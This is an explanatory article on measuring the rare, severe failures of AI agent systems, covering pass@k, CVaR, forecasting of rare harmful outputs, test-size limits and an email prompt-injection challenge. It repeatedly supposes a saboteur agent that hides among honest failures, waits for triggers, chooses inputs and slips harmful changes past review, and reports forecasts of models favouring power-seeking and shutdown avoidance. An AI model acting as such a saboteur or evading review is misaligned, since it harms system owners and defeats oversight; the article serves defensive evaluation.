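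A defender has to stop every attack. If a defense stops each attack with probability 90%, independently of the others, it has a 43% chance of stopping eight in a row, so the attacker has a 57% chance of getting through at least once. The attacker's pass@k (the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds) is always 1 minus the defender's pass^k (the chance of stopping all k).

For a given average accuracy, unequal difficulty raises pass^k and lowers pass@k. An agent that always passes 90% of its tasks and always fails the rest has an average accuracy, pass@8 and pass^8 of 90%. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each task has the same average accuracy, but it would need checks on every task, while the first agent would need somebody to take over the tasks it always fails.

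Testers don't need a new experiment for every value of k. If c of n independent runs on a task succeeded, the chance that k runs picked at random from those n include a success is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 2 successes in 20 runs, this puts pass@5 at 45%. Putting the observed 10% into the simple formula gives 41%, and that shortcut is too low on average. Neither method works for an attacker who adapts, since the order of the attempts then matters.

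A saboteur's chances of success follow pass@k if a single harmful change is enough, and pass^k if it has to stay hidden through a long series of harmful acts. With a 10% risk of discovery per act, it has a 43% chance of staying hidden through eight acts.

### When attackers get another attempt

Anthropic calls its tests with 200 attempts deliberately permissive, because real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and every failure may give them away. The second point is easy to add to the formula. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, exposes the attacker with probability d, and otherwise fails unnoticed. Sooner or later the attack ends in success or exposure, and

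probability of eventual success = s / (s + d).

If each attempt has a 3% chance of success (s = 3%) and no risk of exposure, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt also carries a 10% risk of exposure, that chance falls to 23%, and planning more than 100 attempts would not raise it.

The same reasoning changes the comparison of systems A and B. Review caught 199 of the saboteur's 200 harmful changes in B, so the owner must have left the saboteur in place after every catch. If both owners had removed the saboteur after the first catch, an average of about three harmful changes would have gotten through in A (0.75 / 0.25) instead of 30, and 0.005 in B instead of one. B's advantage would have grown from a factor of 30 to about 600.

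To gain this benefit, a reviewer has to recognize a harmful change as sabotage and trace it to the right component. That may be hard, because honest agents also write a lot of insecure code. If the reviewer sends every harmful change it catches back to the author as an ordinary bug to fix, the saboteur can try again.

Lockouts, which block an attacker after a few failures, have a similar weakness. An outsider who can buy access to the same model can practice in private and use only an attack that has already worked, so the real target receives a single attempt. In CAISI's tests, the attack success rate rose from 57% to 80% over 25 attempts, which shows how much extra attempts can help, although practice on a copy won't transfer perfectly to a system with different tools and instructions.

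Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If it hijacks 0.2% of the agents that read it, it will hijack about two in a thousand, even though each agent sees it only once. Sending more emails costs almost nothing, so a low success rate does little to deter attackers.

The first success matters more when nobody can undo it. If an attack only makes an agent send harmless junk mail, the owner will care mostly about the number of successes. Over k attempts with an average success rate of p, the expected number is k × p, even when scenarios differ in difficulty. If the agent wires away a company's savings or publishes its customers' medical records, the first success does most of the damage, so the probability of at least one success matters most.

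A saboteur inside the system rarely has to do anything extra to get another attempt, because new tasks arrive as part of its job. In system A or B, it could have up to 10,000 opportunities.

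## Measuring the severity of the rarest losses

A rate of harmful outputs counts a leaked test password the same as a stolen payroll. To measure the damage from a system's worst failures, a tester has to assign a loss to each one and then summarize the losses. The usual summaries are expected loss, value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR), which can differ by a factor of several hundred for the same system.

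### Expected loss, value at risk and CVaR

Suppose that in systems A and B, every change that fails its tests or gets caught in review costs $100 in extra work. Of the 30 unnoticed harmful changes in A, 29 cost $10,000 each and one costs $5 million. The single unnoticed harmful change in B costs $50,000.

| Cost of a change | Changes in A | Changes in B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9,110 | 8,400 |
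| $100 | 860 | 1,599 |
| $10,000 | 29 | 0 |
| $50,000 | 0 | 1 |
| $5 million | 1 | 0 |

The expected loss is the average cost per change:

A: (860 × $100 + 29 × $10,000 + $5,000,000) / 10,000 = $537.60

B: (1,599 × $100 + $50,000) / 10,000 = $20.99

Unlike accuracy, expected loss rises when failures concentrate on high-stakes tasks. But it doesn't show whether the total comes from many small losses or a few huge ones. A system that loses $100 on every change has the same expected loss as one that loses $1 million on one change in 10,000. A company could treat the $100 losses as a running cost, but a single $1 million loss might bankrupt it.

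The 99% value at risk is the smallest loss that at least 99% of changes do not exceed. In system A, 99.7% of changes cost $100 or less, and in system B, 99.99% do. Far fewer than 99% cost nothing in either system, so the 99% value at risk is $100 for both.

The 99% value at risk does not depend on the size of the losses above the threshold. If each of A's 30 unnoticed changes cost $1 billion, A's value at risk would still be $100. A saboteur that does harm in fewer than 1% of outputs can therefore do any amount of damage without raising the value at risk much.

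CVaR is the average loss within the worst given share of cases. The worst 1% of 10,000 changes is 100 changes. In A, these are the 30 unnoticed ones and 70 that cost $100. In B, they are the one unnoticed change and 99 that cost $100. The 99% CVaR is therefore

A: ($5,000,000 + 29 × $10,000 + 70 × $100) / 100 = $52,970

B: ($50,000 + 99 × $100) / 100 = $599

Some papers use a slightly different definition. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026), which applies CVaR to the worst rewards in training, averages every outcome at or beyond the value at risk. This usually gives the same answer, but not when many cases tie at the threshold. In A, 890 changes cost $100 or more, and averaging them all would give $6,040 instead of $52,970. A formula that goes back to Rockafellar and colleagues (2000) handles ties correctly:

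99% CVaR = value at risk + (average excess over the value at risk) / 0.01.

The excess is the part of a loss above the threshold, or zero for smaller losses. In A it averages $528.70 over all changes, so the CVaR is $100 + $528.70/0.01 = $52,970.

Comparing CVaR with expected loss shows how much of the total loss comes from the worst changes. The worst 1% of changes account for 98.5% of A's total loss but only 29% of B's. A's owner should therefore improve the review, while B's owner would save more by raising task accuracy, because 1,400 ordinary failed changes make up two-thirds of B's losses.

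### How much one event can decide

If the $5 million change in A had done no damage, A's CVaR would be $2,971 instead of $52,970, and its expected loss would be $37.60 instead of $537.60. That one change, out of 10,000, accounts for 94% of A's CVaR.

Luck therefore has a large effect on the result. Suppose $5 million losses occur in A once in 10,000 changes on average, independently of one another. A test of 10,000 changes then has a 37% chance of including no such loss, which gives a measured CVaR of about $3,000. It has a 37% chance of including exactly one, which gives about $53,000, and a 26% chance of including more, which gives at least $103,000. A tester should publish the CVaR with and without the largest single loss, and the size of that loss.

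B has a lower expected loss and a lower CVaR than A, with or without the $5 million change, but the two measures can disagree. If the $5 million loss is again left out and A's other 29 unnoticed changes cost $4,000 each instead of $10,000, A's expected loss is $20.20, slightly below B's $20.99, because B loses more money on routine failures. A's CVaR is still $1,231, about twice B's $599, because A does more serious harm.

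### CVaR scores for language models

Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, use a related measure to limit what an agent may do. Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR to compare models. They gave 11 models the same 901 prompts on socially sensitive subjects. Three language models then judged each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. For each of these four, the judges' combined score h runs from 0 (no harm) to almost 1. The risk of an answer is the sum over all four of

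−ln(1 − h).

A score of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the risk and a score of 0.99 adds 4.6, so severe problems count heavily. The researchers calculated each model's average risk over all prompts and its 95% CVaR, the average over roughly the 45 worst. These are six of the 11 models:

| Model | Average risk | 95% CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.69 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 |
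| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.209 | 5.29 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 |

Ranking the 11 models by CVaR instead of the average changes only the order of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which swap second and third place. Their confidence intervals overlap on both measures, so the swap could be due to chance.

GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth by both average risk and CVaR, although Abhishek and colleagues present them as a pair whose order depends on the measure. Abhishek and colleagues also write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in their main results, any two models whose CVaRs differ twofold have averages that differ by even more.

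The likely reason is that these were ordinary failures, and models that did badly on average also did badly on their worst prompts. A saboteur would have every reason to do well on average and fail badly on a few prompts. The CVaR figures still show how concentrated each model's risk is. The worst 5% of prompts contributed about half of Claude Sonnet 4.5's total risk but only a fifth of Llama 3.1 405B's, so a developer could remove much of the remaining risk in Claude, the safer model, by fixing its behavior on a few prompts.

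### Forecasting from the largest observed risks

A CVaR calculated from a test can include only losses that occurred in the test. Popular models answer billions of queries a day, so harms too rare to appear in any test will still happen. Several research groups have tried to estimate the probability of such harms before they occur.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) measures each query's probability, however small, of producing a harmful behavior and examines how the largest probabilities grow as the number of queries increases.

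Their method assumes that if p is the probability for the riskiest query in n, then −log p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. Then −log p has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Reducing it by another third gives about 2.67 for the riskiest query in 10,000, a probability of about 1 in 460. The next step gives 1.78 for the riskiest in 100,000, or about 1 in 60. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten largest probabilities in the test and extend it.

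They tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 queries per substance. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the largest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

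Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most test queries provide little information about the worst ones, and a simpler method that fits a bell curve to the transformed probabilities of all the queries, instead of just the top ten, underestimated the risk 72% of the time.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were off by at most one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by more than three on average. In many of these cases the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, since the average absolute error stayed below two percentage points.

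Jones and colleagues also forecast behavior closer to sabotage. They gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions for its job and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of an answer favoring these actions were off by five percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no instructions in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. A developer most needs a forecast in those cases, because the test itself showed no problem. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does when it can act.

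### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe version

Most of these forecasts relied on the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which is easy to calculate but misses every other way of giving the same information. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of any harmful answer to a given query. They adjust the model's internal activity to create a version that gives harmful answers much more often. Then they sample answers from this version and correct for its difference from the original model, a technique called importance sampling.

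Let p(x) be the probability that the original model writes answer x, and q(x) the probability that the unsafe version does. Let h(x) be 1 if a judge considers the answer harmful and 0 if not. Then

probability of harm = average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x) over answers from the unsafe version.

Weighting each sample by p(x) / q(x) corrects for the oversampling. Suppose the original model gives one particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it half the time. In 500 samples, the original would probably never give it. The unsafe version would give it about 250 times, each with a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated rate for the original model is then 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001, which is correct.

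Real answers have very different weights, and a few heavy ones can dominate the average. The unsafe version must also be able to produce every harmful answer that the original could. The researchers therefore blend the unsafe version with the original and search for the blend that gives the most stable estimates. This method matched the results of ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

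To show why such estimates matter, they also asked five models the same 313 harmful questions over and over, using ordinary sampling. The table gives the share of questions that produced at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

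Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.6% to 74.0%. It looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B below about 1,000 answers per question and less safe above that.

Judging errors add up over many answers, but they probably explain only part of this rise. Even if the judge was wrong about every answer it marked harmful from Olmo-3-7B, its error rate would be only about 2 in 100,000. That rate would explain about 18% of questions for Llama-3.1-8B, not 74%. Errors could explain the rest only if the judge made them much more often with Llama's answers.

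The method requires access to a model's parameters, so an outsider can't use it on most commercial models. The tests also covered only small models that answer a single question without reasoning at length first, which is very different from an agent that works for hours.

### Estimating rare behavior from outside

A method published in September 2026 needs nothing except the ability to send prompts and read replies. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, break a rare event into a series of more common ones:

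P(extreme) = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × … × P(extreme, given the last level).

One test of this method estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a medium reasoning setting, writes a reply of at least 6,000 tokens. Excessively long replies waste money. The test began with 1,000 random prompts and kept the 10% with the longest replies, all at least 492 tokens. Making small changes to these prompts, and rejecting any whose replies fell below 492 tokens, produced a new set of 1,000. The top 10% of that set had replies of at least 1,022 tokens, which became the cutoff for building the next set. The top 10% of that one reached 2,243 tokens. In the last set, built with that cutoff, 23.3% of replies reached 6,000 tokens. The estimated probability for a random prompt is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233, or about 1 in 4,300.

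The estimate took 3,700 replies. The same number of random prompts would have produced a 6,000-token reply about once on average, which is too few for a useful estimate. In four comparisons with direct counts of more common events, the average estimates fell within the statistical error of the counts. The researchers make no claim about accuracy for much rarer events.

Eshra and colleagues use prompts that are strings of tokens, generated from random numbers with the help of a separate small model. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts, a sign of how little they resemble normal requests. Switching to a different small model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The estimate for endless repetition in Qwen3.8-27B, for example, fell from 5.0% to 0.09%. The researchers therefore describe their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not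 as estimates of how often a behavior occurs in real use.

### When the saboteur can change the inputs

All of these methods estimate risk for a particular distribution of inputs, and an attacker can change that distribution. Suppose one input in 1,000 is a dangerous kind that leads to severe harm 10% of the time, and the others are harmless. The overall risk is 1 in 10,000 per input. An attacker who sends only the dangerous kind raises it to 1 in 10 without changing the model. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution, and acknowledge that attackers may adapt their queries to the model.

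Small changes in a question's wording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful questions in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the target model's safeguards. For one question, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700. In a subset of 100 questions, 11% produced at least one harmful answer in 100 samples with the original wording, and 61% did with the most dangerous rewording. In a team of agents, one agent often writes another's instructions, so a saboteur in that position could choose the wording.

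Financial measures of rare losses have a similar problem. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language models in financial markets, lists stable loss distributions among the assumptions behind value at risk and conditional value at risk (CVaR). That assumption fails when market conditions change, and a saboteur can deliberately make it fail.

Harm from a saboteur that waits for a trigger is even harder to measure. The trend line that Jones and colleagues extend would not reflect harm that practically never occurs without the trigger. The step-by-step method of Eshra and colleagues needs behavior that worsens gradually, so it would not work on a saboteur that goes straight from normal work to serious harm. Importance sampling that never includes the trigger would correctly find the sampled inputs safe, but it would miss the harm.

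More realistic test inputs help with part of this. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested OpenAI models on conversations like those in real use and usefully predicted how often the models misbehaved after release. The models showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as they did in real use, which should make it harder for a saboteur to behave well only during tests. But Eshra and colleagues point out that this approach loses precision when the behavior is very rare, and past conversations can't include an attack that nobody has tried yet.

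For systems A and B, a tester can at least remove the saboteur's choice of target from the calculation. Assume that every unnoticed harmful change hits the most valuable target within reach, here $5 million. The 99% CVaR becomes

A: (30 × $5,000,000 + 70 × $100) / 100 = $1,500,070

B: (1 × $5,000,000 + 99 × $100) / 100 = $50,099

A is now 30 times as bad as B. It was 88 times as bad in the original figures, but only five times as bad without the $5 million loss, so much of the earlier comparison depended on which targets the saboteur happened to choose. The new figures still depend on how many harmful changes get past review, and another saboteur might get more of them through. Limiting what any component can reach would lower both figures. If no single change could cost more than $100,000, they would fall to $30,070 for A and $1,099 for B.

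### Putting a price on harm

The harm from a leaked medical record or a weakened safety check is less obvious to quantify than the loss from a stolen payment. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (2025), which develops a way to choose combinations of agents by their tail risk, names this difficulty as a limitation. For language model agents, a tester may have to rely on human or AI judges, who can be expensive and inconsistent.

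The judges that Abhishek and colleagues used agreed only moderately on which answers were worse. On a scale where 0 means no relation between two judges' rankings and 1 means identical rankings, agreement between pairs of judges averaged between 0.46 and 0.70. Two of the three judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the models under test. But leaving out any one judge had little effect on the ranking of models, so the ranking seems more reliable than the individual scores.

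The scale also determines how large a difference looks. Abhishek and colleagues calculated CVaR a second time, using the same answers and judges but a harm score that can't exceed 1. On that scale, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 0.77 and Llama 3.1 405B almost 1, so the safest model's worst answers look about three-quarters as bad as the riskiest model's. On the logarithmic scale, they look a fifth as bad.

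Some choices about how to measure severity are moral rather than technical. Abhishek and colleagues score bias by giving 65% of the weight to its severity and 35% to the number of kinds present, and they call this a normative judgment that others might reasonably make differently. A narrow scale, such as the one Rabanser and colleagues use, can also hide the losses that conditional value at risk (CVaR) should reveal.

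A tester has to judge how much each harm costs, but can make those judgments easy to change. If the results list every harm with its assigned cost, a hospital and a software company can each substitute their own figures and recalculate the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

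## The case for averages and the testing that other measures need

A system that refused every task would score perfectly on measures of harm and attacks, and only a measure of usefulness, such as task accuracy, would show that it was useless. Averages also need far fewer trials than measures of rare harm, which can require tens of thousands and sometimes more than anyone could run.

### What averages do well

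Average accuracy is easy to measure and compare. With 500 tasks, a tester can measure an accuracy of 90% with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, and anyone can later run the same tasks on another system. The success rate of an adaptive attack depends on the attacker as well as the system. In Anthropic's coding tests, for example, a stronger attacker raised the success rate against Claude Opus 5 from about 3% to 91%.

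Expected loss, which is also an average, is a good basis for a budget when losses are small and independent. Suppose a company's agents handle a million tasks a year, and each task has an independent 1% chance of an error that costs $100 to fix. The expected loss is $1 million a year, with a standard deviation of about $10,000. The actual total will almost always fall between $970,000 and $1.03 million, so the company would learn little more from a measure of rare losses.

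This only works if the losses are independent. If one shared fault had a 1% chance each year of spoiling all million tasks, the expected loss would still be $1 million, but the company would lose nothing in most years and $100 million in a bad one. A saboteur can also cause many losses at once.

Averages also help an agent's owner decide whether a defense is worth using. The filter that stopped every attack in Sakib and colleagues' tests also lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by 37.5 percentage points. If an agent receives 100,000 tasks a year and each completed task is worth $10, that filter costs $375,000 a year in lost work. It might be well worth that for an agent with access to a payroll, but not for one that only summarizes newsletters. A ranking by worst-case attack success would favor the filter in both cases.

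Worst-case scores can therefore reward a developer for stopping attacks that nobody would make, such as one that takes an expert a month and steals something worth a few dollars. A good threat model excludes such attacks. However, this objection is weaker when the saboteur is inside the system, because it may be able to attempt an attack with almost no effort.

### Surviving most changes instead of all

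Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, defined one for image classifiers. Take a picture x with the correct label y, and alter it slightly by adding a random change δ. A classifier h is probabilistically robust on that picture if

P(h(x + δ) ≠ y) ≤ ρ,

where ρ is the share of changes that may cause an error. With ρ = 0.01, the classifier has to label at least 99% of the altered versions correctly. Worst-case robustness would require it to label all of them correctly.

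Robey and colleagues argue that a few rare changes cause most of the extra error that comes from requiring worst-case robustness. For a simplified two-class problem, they proved that this extra error disappears as the number of dimensions in the data grows if ρ is above zero, but remains if ρ is exactly zero.

They then trained a classifier to minimize the conditional value at risk of its errors over random changes to each picture. These are results for CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs:

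| Training method | Correct on unaltered photos | Correct on at least 99% of random changes | Correct under deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| On attacked photos (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistic | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

The probabilistic method handled random changes best and kept almost all of its ordinary accuracy. But it offered no protection against an attacker who searched for a harmful change instead of picking one at random.

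Worst-case training doesn't always reduce ordinary accuracy by much. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one form of it lowered ordinary accuracy only from 99.37% to 99.16%, while raising accuracy under attack from 0.01% to 94.45%. The probabilistic method reached 26.03% accuracy under attack.

Probabilistic robustness works for measuring how well agent systems handle accidental variation, such as the many ways users phrase the same request. It is a poor measure of sabotage resistance because a saboteur can look for the exceptional cases in which the system fails.

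### The two most exposed secrets

Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020), in *Bayes Security*, proposed a compromise for systems that have to protect secrets. An attacker sees a system's output and makes the best possible guess at the secret behind it. The researchers compare the attacker's error rate with and without the output:

β = (error rate with the output) / (error rate without it).

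A β of 1 means that the output reveals nothing, and a β of 0 means that the attacker always guesses correctly. β depends on how likely each secret was beforehand, and Bayes security is the lowest β across all possible starting probabilities. The researchers proved that this minimum occurs when the only possible secrets are the two that are easiest to tell apart, and both are equally likely.

Suppose an attacker watches an encrypted connection and can see only whether a download is small or large. Page 1 produces a small download 90% of the time, page 2 80% and page 3 30%. If all three pages are equally likely, seeing the size lowers the attacker's error rate from 66.7% to 46.7%, so β is 0.7. If the attacker knows that the user visited either page 1 or page 3, the error rate falls from 50% to 20%, and β is 0.4. The Bayes security of this connection is therefore 0.4.

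Bayes security avoids the problem that Aerni and colleagues found in privacy scores, where an average over all records hid the most exposed ones, but it still averages over outputs. If a system publishes its secret once in 1,000 uses and otherwise reveals nothing, its Bayes security is 0.999. After 1,000 independent uses with the same secret, it falls to 0.37.

That system would fail a stricter standard, differential privacy, which limits how strongly any single output can favor one secret over another. Chatzikokolakis and colleagues argue that this standard is often too strict, because protecting against every kind of attacker and even the least likely outputs can make a system much less useful. In one of their examples, a system with a million possible secrets reports the true one about 2% of the time and otherwise picks another at random. This protection is weak by the standard of differential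 privacy, but an attacker who has narrowed the secret down to two equally likely candidates would guess correctly only 51.1% of the time.

That average is less reassuring than it looks, because in the 2% of cases where the system reports the true secret, this attacker can be almost certain of it, with odds of about 22,000 to 1. Bayes security also assumes an attacker that only watches and guesses, so it doesn't cover a saboteur that tampers with the system.

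### How many clean tests a claim needs

Measures of rare harm need many more tests than averages do. Suppose a system fails each of n independent trials with probability p. It then passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean test, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

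p ≈ 3 / n.

By the rule of three, supporting a claim that a system fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 trials without a failure, and supporting a claim of less than 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. If each trial is an hour of agent work, 100 copies of the agent could finish 30,000 trials in under two weeks. Testing a claim of less than one in a million would take the same 100 copies more than three years. Importance sampling can reduce these numbers, but only for testers with access to the model's parameters.

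Common safety tests are much smaller. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight sets of test prompts, the largest of which has 2,100. A perfect result on that set gives an upper limit of 0.14% on the rate of harmful responses. A model that responds harmfully to one such prompt in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of a perfect result on AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, and about a 12% chance on the largest set.

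A test with a few failures can still support a claim, but it has to be longer. The upper limit, called an exact or Clopper–Pearson limit, is the failure rate at which there would be only a 5% chance of seeing so few failures. The usual standard error formula doesn't work here because it gives an error of zero when there are no failures.

| Failures in n trials | Upper limit | Trials needed to claim less than 1 in 10,000 |
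|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | About 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | About 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | About 63,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | About 78,000 |

In the invented system B, one harmful change in 10,000 got past review. But the upper limit on that rate is 0.047%, so B's owner can't yet claim an undetected harm rate below 1 in 2,200.

Related test cases count for less. Suppose a tester writes 300 scenarios and rewords each one 100 times, which makes 30,000 trials. If a system always treats all versions of a scenario alike, the tester has really run only 300 trials, and the upper limit is 1%, not 0.01%. In general, if each scenario has m versions and their results have a correlation of r, the effective number of trials is roughly

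n / (1 + (m − 1) × r).

Even a correlation of 0.1 would reduce the 30,000 trials to about 2,750 and raise the limit to 0.11%.

Repeating the same prompt is still useful for measuring how reliable one answer is. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) reports that estimated failure rates started near zero with few samples and settled only after a moderate number of repeats.

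### Six thousand failed attacks

In a public challenge in 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant an email address and a file of secrets, and invited strangers to make it leak them. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short set of security instructions. According to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and nobody succeeded.

The rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.05% per attempt (3 / 6,000) and 0.15% per person (3 / 2,000). Both limits assume that the attempts or people were independent, and they apply only to similar attackers under similar conditions.

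The attempts were clearly not independent. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026), written when 4,000 emails had arrived, describes one person who sent 20 variations in four minutes. Around the 500th email, the assistant noted that it was probably the target of a coordinated security exercise. It also began to skip emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval, the organizer, had to restart it several times. An assistant that handles its owner's ordinary mail would have less reason to be suspicious, and skipping messages would make it less useful.

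The rules on the challenge's website (hackmyclaw, 2026) also narrowed the threat model by allowing attacks only by email and banning automated mass sending. Attackers were told that failed attempts would get no reply, so they had little chance to learn from their failures. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who could exchange 20 messages with the assistant would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once.

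Gray Swan's automated attacker hijacked the same model much more often, in 17.8% of single attempts in a graphical interface. This doesn't contradict the 0.05% limit, because the attacker and the task were both different. Willison takes the challenge as a sign that models have become much harder to hijack, but still advises against using them where a successful attack could do irreversible damage.

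### Why testing can't establish ultra-high reliability

Engineers who write software for aircraft faced a more extreme version of this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of at most one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met it would fail about once every ten billion hours, so a tester would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. By the rule of three, those 10,000 copies would have to run for about 340 years without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the system met the requirement.

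Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement still takes too long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to six programs from an earlier experiment. Before testers could predict the required reliability, they would have to find and remove a certain number of bugs. Finding the last of those bugs alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps less than it would if the versions failed independently, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. If each version failed independently once in a million runs, two or more would fail together about three times in a trillion. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of one program failed together much more often than independence would predict.

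Even a very long test can miss such shared failures. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and if the versions failed independently, joint failures would be extremely rare. If they actually happened once in ten million hours, a tester could run the system for 100 years and still have about a 92% chance of seeing none.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record says about the future. For an observer with no earlier evidence about the system, they calculated that after t₀ hours without failure,

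probability of another t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 is therefore 50%, and the chance of another 10,000 is 9%. An observer with good reasons to trust the system could be more confident, but those reasons would have to come from outside the test. A developer's past successes add limited assurance. After ten successful projects out of ten, a similar calculation gives a chance of 11/12, or about 92%, that the next one will succeed.

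A repair also weakens the evidence from earlier testing, because it can introduce a new fault. To be confident in the repaired system, a tester has to run it for a long time again.

Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large computer systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation. Random tests would almost never find such a fault, but a saboteur that knew of it and controlled the program's inputs could trigger it at will.

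Most agent systems don't need to be as reliable as an aircraft, but the largest ones may run so often that even a one-in-a-billion failure would happen every year.

### Claims that need limits on access

Ordinary testing can support a claim that a stated kind of attack succeeds less than once in 1,000 or 10,000 attempts. A developer also needs a proof about the system's structure, or a limit on what its components can reach, to support a claim that a disaster is rarer than one in a million, that no behavior by a hostile component can cause one, or that an irreversible loss will never happen.

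Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the system around the software so that nobody has to rely on the software being near-perfect. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which engineers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs to be safer than that needs additional safety mechanisms that are separate from the software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the engineering standard IEC 61508 also recognizes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate statistically.

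A second reviewer may add little protection, because it may miss the same changes as the first. A spending limit, by contrast, caps the loss whatever the agent or its reviewers do. If a bank rejects every transfer above $10,000, the agent can't send more than that in one transfer, even if a message persuades it to try. It could still send many smaller transfers, so the bank also needs a limit on the daily total.

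Such limits can fail too, but they are easier to check than an agent. Littlewood and Strigini favor separate, simple safety systems for this reason. Developers can sometimes prove that such a system follows its specification, and with modern proof checkers, errors in the proofs are much less of a concern. A proof still doesn't show that the specification covers every danger. For example, a proof that a program enforces the transfer limit wouldn't help if the agent could also pay by credit card.

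The assistant in the email challenge had no such limit. It could read the secrets and was technically able to send email, and the only restriction was an instruction not to reveal anything. If Irarrázaval had kept the file out of its reach, no email could have made it leak the contents. But the assistant would have been less useful, since it can't log in to its owner's accounts without passwords. A separate program could hold the passwords and log in on its behalf, but the owner would then have to limit what the assistant could do in each account.
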